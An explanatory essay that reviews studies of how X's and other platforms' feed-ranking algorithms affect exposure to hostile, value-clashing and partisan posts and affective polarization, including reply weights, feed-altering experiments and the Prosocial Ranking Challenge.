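People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X tended to pick the posts from those accounts that matched their values less well. Across all users, the correlation between their values and those in the posts X promoted was −0.15. A replication gave −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The difference between the parties therefore seems reliable, but it is unclear whether X's ranking conflicts with Republicans' values at all. Democrats also thought X served their values less well than Republicans did, though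 both groups overestimated how well it did so.

### How much replies can explain

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the clash. Only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded consisted of replies, but X weighted replies heavily. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists the weights that X published in 2023 as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. If all the other engagement had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the points. On this account, when a Democrat argues with posts they object to, X shows them more such posts, and they argue with those as well.

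The idea is plausible but rests on little data. The team recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies.

On average, replies were also close to neutral rather than strongly opposed to users' values. If two-thirds of what X learns comes from replies and one-third from likes, the weighted average of the two correlations in the table is about 0.04 for Democrats and 0.11 for Republicans. Averaging correlations is crude, but both figures are positive. The promoted posts had correlations of −0.23 and −0.04, so something else must have contributed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the case by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, more than 90% of engagement was likes and reposts, which went mostly to posts that fitted users' values.

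X may promote the same values in every user's feed, which could explain much of the rest. Epstein and colleagues' description implies that they estimated one promotion score per value across all users, so each party's figures depend partly on what its supporters value. If X promoted tradition to everyone, Democrats who care little about tradition would see posts that clash with their values even if X had learned nothing from their replies. This would fit the experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off, in which ranking raised the conservative share of political posts for both camps. Epstein and colleagues also found that the posts with the most engagement across X expressed values closer to those of Republicans. They say researchers still need to test the reply explanation with an experiment.

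Li and Gao interpret replies in the opposite way, as a sign of careful thought, because writing one takes more effort than clicking "like". In their collection of tweets about the 2024 election, replies made up 33% of the engagement with tweets from low-credibility sources and 46% of the engagement with those from high-credibility sources. They propose holding a post back until the system predicts enough replies and quotes, which are reposts with a comment. In their simulation, this reduced the exposure of low-credibility tweets without reducing engagement. But if many replies are angry, the same rule would favour posts that provoke. To avoid this, X would have to consider the content of replies as well as their number.

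### What X says it has changed

The day after the study appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said X no longer favoured replies in this way. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as confirming that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". He said X had fixed this a month earlier by multiplying the effect of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, and that this cut "ragebait" (posts written to provoke) by an order of magnitude. Li and Gao report that the weights X published in August 2026 reduced the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.

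An example shows why the boost could matter more than the lower weight. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's agreeable post and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a stranger's provocative post, the chances are 2% and 3%. Ignoring all other actions, and keeping a like at 0.5, the scores are:

| Ranking | Friend's agreeable post | Stranger's provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| Reply worth 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.415 |
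| Reply worth 5 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Reply worth 5, multiplied by 15 for friends | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Lowering the weight narrows the gap but leaves the provocative post ahead. The boost reverses the order, although it would also reward a friend for being provocative.

Bier's quoted statement gives no data and does not define "friend". This matters because Epstein's team studied only posts from accounts that people followed. If X counts all of those accounts as friends, the boost would make predicted replies more important in choosing among their posts. If it counts only people who follow each other, posts by the politicians and activists a user follows would rank lower relative to friends' posts.

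X has kept adjusting its ranking. In early December 2026, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the latest public code, described labels that would remove all the points a post earns for replies if it was written to bait them. Mick could not confirm that X had activated these labels. Epstein's results therefore describe X as it was in autumn 2024, and nobody outside the company has shown how much today's feed differs.

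### Engaging posts that people say they don't want

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts those people followed. The participants rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They answered further questions about the political tweets. The table gives the differences between the two sets of tweets in standard deviations.

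| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Distance of political tweets from the centre | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
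| Wanting such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranked feed was slightly better than a chronological one at choosing tweets people wanted to see, but it was worse at choosing political tweets. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the ranked feed, so a feed can hold people's attention with posts they would rather not see, at least in politics.

The ratings of the two political sides are weaker evidence about attitudes. Participants said after each tweet whether it made them feel better or worse about each side, and that feeling might last only until the next tweet. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

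Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore favour agreeable items more than ranking by engagement does.

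This result may partly reflect a shortage of civil tweets from the other side, since there were only 20 tweets per person and half of them were picked for engagement. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

The wording of the question could matter too. Milli and colleagues asked about tweets one at a time, and people may want a balanced feed but object to most of the posts that would balance it. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) considered the diversity and balance of their feeds as a whole.

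Another option is to let people choose the values that the feed promotes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between the order of posts in such feeds and their order in X's engagement ranking. Epstein, whose colleagues developed this approach, told 404 Media that it could produce "value echo chambers", in which people see only posts that express their own values.

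### Side, values and tone

Some studies find that feeds favour agreeable posts, and others find that they favour provocative ones. Both findings can be right, because the studies measure different properties of a post. A post can take the reader's side and be hostile, or take the other side and be polite. It can also express values that clash with the reader's while supporting a policy the reader likes. The table classifies five invented posts for a Democrat who cares most about looking after people and least about tradition and rules.

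| Post | Agreeable? | Clashes with the reader's values? | Hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A liberal activist calls Republicans heartless monsters for cutting food aid | Yes | No | Yes |
| A conservative commentator says Democrats hate families and tradition | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Republican senator calmly defends school prayer as a tradition | No | Yes | No |
| A Democratic mayor asks everyone to obey a new gun law because rules are rules | Yes | Yes | No |
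| A Republican doctor argues politely that charities look after the poor better than the state does | No | No | No |

If X promoted the activist's post, an audit of political sides would show a bias towards agreeable items, Milli's measure would show more hostility, and Epstein's would show no clash of values. If X promoted the commentator's post, the audit would show more opposing content, Milli's measure would again show more hostility, and Epstein's would show a clash. Milli's measure rises in both cases, so it can't show by itself whether a feed has become more one-sided.

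The mayor's post shows that values can clash without involving the other political side. Epstein's results do not establish that X showed Democrats more Republican posts, especially since all the posts came from accounts those users had chosen to follow.

The Democrat in the example might repost the activist and reply angrily to the commentator. A ranking that rewards both reposts and replies would then promote hostile posts from both sides, while the senator and the doctor would rank lower because their posts give people little reason to react. The feed would become more hostile whether or not the balance between the two sides changed.

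### Turning hostility down and up

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), a group that included two of Epstein's co-authors, altered real X feeds during the 2024 election campaign to test whether hostile posts change how people feel. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* describes the experiment, and *Science* published the results in 2025. A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For you" feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four of the features counted as hostile.

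The 1,256 participants used X as usual for three days, and for the next seven the extension changed some of their feeds. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group and left the others' feeds alone. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that took the participant's side. Before the changes, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average feed, or about 17 a day. The first experiment cut participants' exposure to them by 91%, and the second raised it by 23%.

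The next day, participants rated people in the other party on a feeling thermometer. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts rated them 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more rated them 2.48 degrees colder than their control group did (0.17 to 4.79).

Each interval only just excludes zero. But the two experiments had separate participants and control groups, and both effects went in the expected direction. If hostility had no effect, two results like these would occur together about once in 1,600 attempts.

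Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results, with a rise of 3.24 degrees when participants saw fewer hostile posts and a fall of 2.56 when they saw more. In the same surveys, anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and rose by about 5 in the second. When participants were asked at the end about their emotions over the whole week, the researchers found no significant effect. Most participants (74%) had not noticed any change in X, so they are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

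The second experiment suggests that agreeable posts can increase affective polarization if they are hostile. The added posts came from people on the reader's own side, so this effect is not the repulsion that some models of influence assume. The experiment does not show whether friendly agreeable posts would have the same effect.

Adding about four hostile posts a day had roughly the same effect as removing 15. This might be partly because every added post attacked the other party, while many of the removed posts must have attacked the participant's own. But the intervals are wide, so the difference per post could be due to chance.

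In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello said the findings appear to contradict the 2020 experiment in which a chronological Facebook feed had no effect on polarization. The results could differ because the experiment on X removed several times as many offending posts. The chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half, but only about 3% of an ordinary Facebook feed was uncivil, so it removed roughly 1.5 uncivil posts in every 100. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly ten hostile posts in every 100, though the two teams defined the offending posts differently.

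The same reasoning may explain why switching X's algorithm on did not increase affective polarization, even though Milli and colleagues found more hostility in the ranked feed. If the ranked feed contained twice as many hostile posts as the chronological one, and feelings respond in proportion, the difference would shift feelings by little more than 1 degree. The experiment that switched the algorithm on and off combined feelings with party loyalty in one measure, and could easily have missed an effect of that size.

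Piccardi and colleagues screened out people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they checked, and nobody took part on a phone. They detected no change in time spent on X, likes or reposts. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, which seems to conflict with what Rathje and colleagues found. Political posts overall attracted more engagement than non-political ones, so a ranking could increase hostility simply by showing more politics.

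### Five other rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested a wider range of changes for much longer. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the five algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Each of the 9,386 participants got one of the algorithms or, in the control group, the platforms' ordinary feeds.

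The main outcome was an index of affective polarization that combined feeling thermometers with questions about being friends with supporters of the other party. The table shows each ranker's effect on this index, in standard deviations.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
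| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took conservative positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
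| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

Overall, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term rise in American affective polarization, which is about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise. Trust in other people generally rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not change significantly.

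The combined effect is significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten main outcomes. Even if none of the ten had changed, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass that test. All five rankers had estimates in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results because the team compared them all with the same control group. If that group was unusually polarized, all five rankers would appear to reduce polarization. Stronger support comes from Piccardi and colleagues, who had already found an effect of similar size with different people.

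The two projects show no sign that the effect builds up. Piccardi's participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party after a week. In the longer project, the whole gap between the parties had narrowed by only 1.5 degrees after several months. The rankers were different, and the extension worked only on computers, so people still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. Even so, if each week had added as much as the first, the effect should have been many times larger. Stray and colleagues think users had probably finished adjusting by the end, and that the effect would continue for as long as a platform kept the new ranking.

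They also expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, because people would then have a reason to write less hostile posts. An experiment on scattered individuals can't test this.

Compared with the control group, the rankers reduced active use of Facebook by 22 seconds a day and Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased active use of X by 19 seconds. The increase on X suggests that its ordinary ranking was not holding attention as well as it could, so a platform would not always lose business by reducing hostility.

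People liked the new feeds slightly less. An index of their experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the fall, with drops of 0.068 and 0.064. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that surprising political posts can be unpleasant, and that the additions may have pushed out posts people cared about.

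### When a feed only adds opposing views

Adding posts from the other side is the simplest remedy for an agreeable feed, but it doesn't control the tone of those posts. Suppose a feed has 80 political posts from the reader's side, of which 10% are hostile, and 20 from the other side, of which 30% are hostile because the system selects posts for engagement. That makes 14 hostile posts. Showing 50 posts from each side, selected the same way, raises the number to 20. If the system selected opposing posts more carefully, so that only 5% were hostile, the balanced feed would contain seven or eight hostile posts.

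Differences in tone might help explain why field experiments with opposing content have produced different results. Piccardi and colleagues contrast Levy's study, in which news from the other side slightly reduced hostility, with Bail's, in which messages from opinion leaders on the other side produced a backlash. Levy's participants followed established news outlets, and Add News, which also supplied professional journalism, reduced polarization by a similar amount. The messages in Bail's study may well have been more combative. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in whether people could easily avoid the content and in whether researchers measured feelings or opinions.

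In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers from Epstein's team argue against showing people opposing views and leaving them to make sense of them on their own. They would rather show posts that cross party lines and appeal to something the reader values, like the Republican doctor's post about charity. Results for such posts are mixed so far. Promoting constructive posts had a significant effect only when the ranker also demoted hostile ones, though the difference between those two rankers could be due to chance. Challenging Stereotypes came closest to Sunstein's "surprising validators", which stop disagreement from growing in Dandekar and colleagues' model, but its effect on polarization was too small to distinguish from zero.

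None of these projects varied the political side and tone of posts separately. An experiment could do so by adding the same number of posts to the feeds of four groups, with each group seeing either civil or hostile posts from either its own side or the other. Of these four combinations, Piccardi and colleagues have tested only hostile posts from the reader's own side. If only hostility matters, both groups shown hostile posts should become colder towards the other party, and the groups shown civil posts should not. If agreement matters too, civil posts from the reader's own side should have some effect. The researchers should also ask about policy opinions, because less hostile feeds may make people like their opponents more without making their own positions less extreme.
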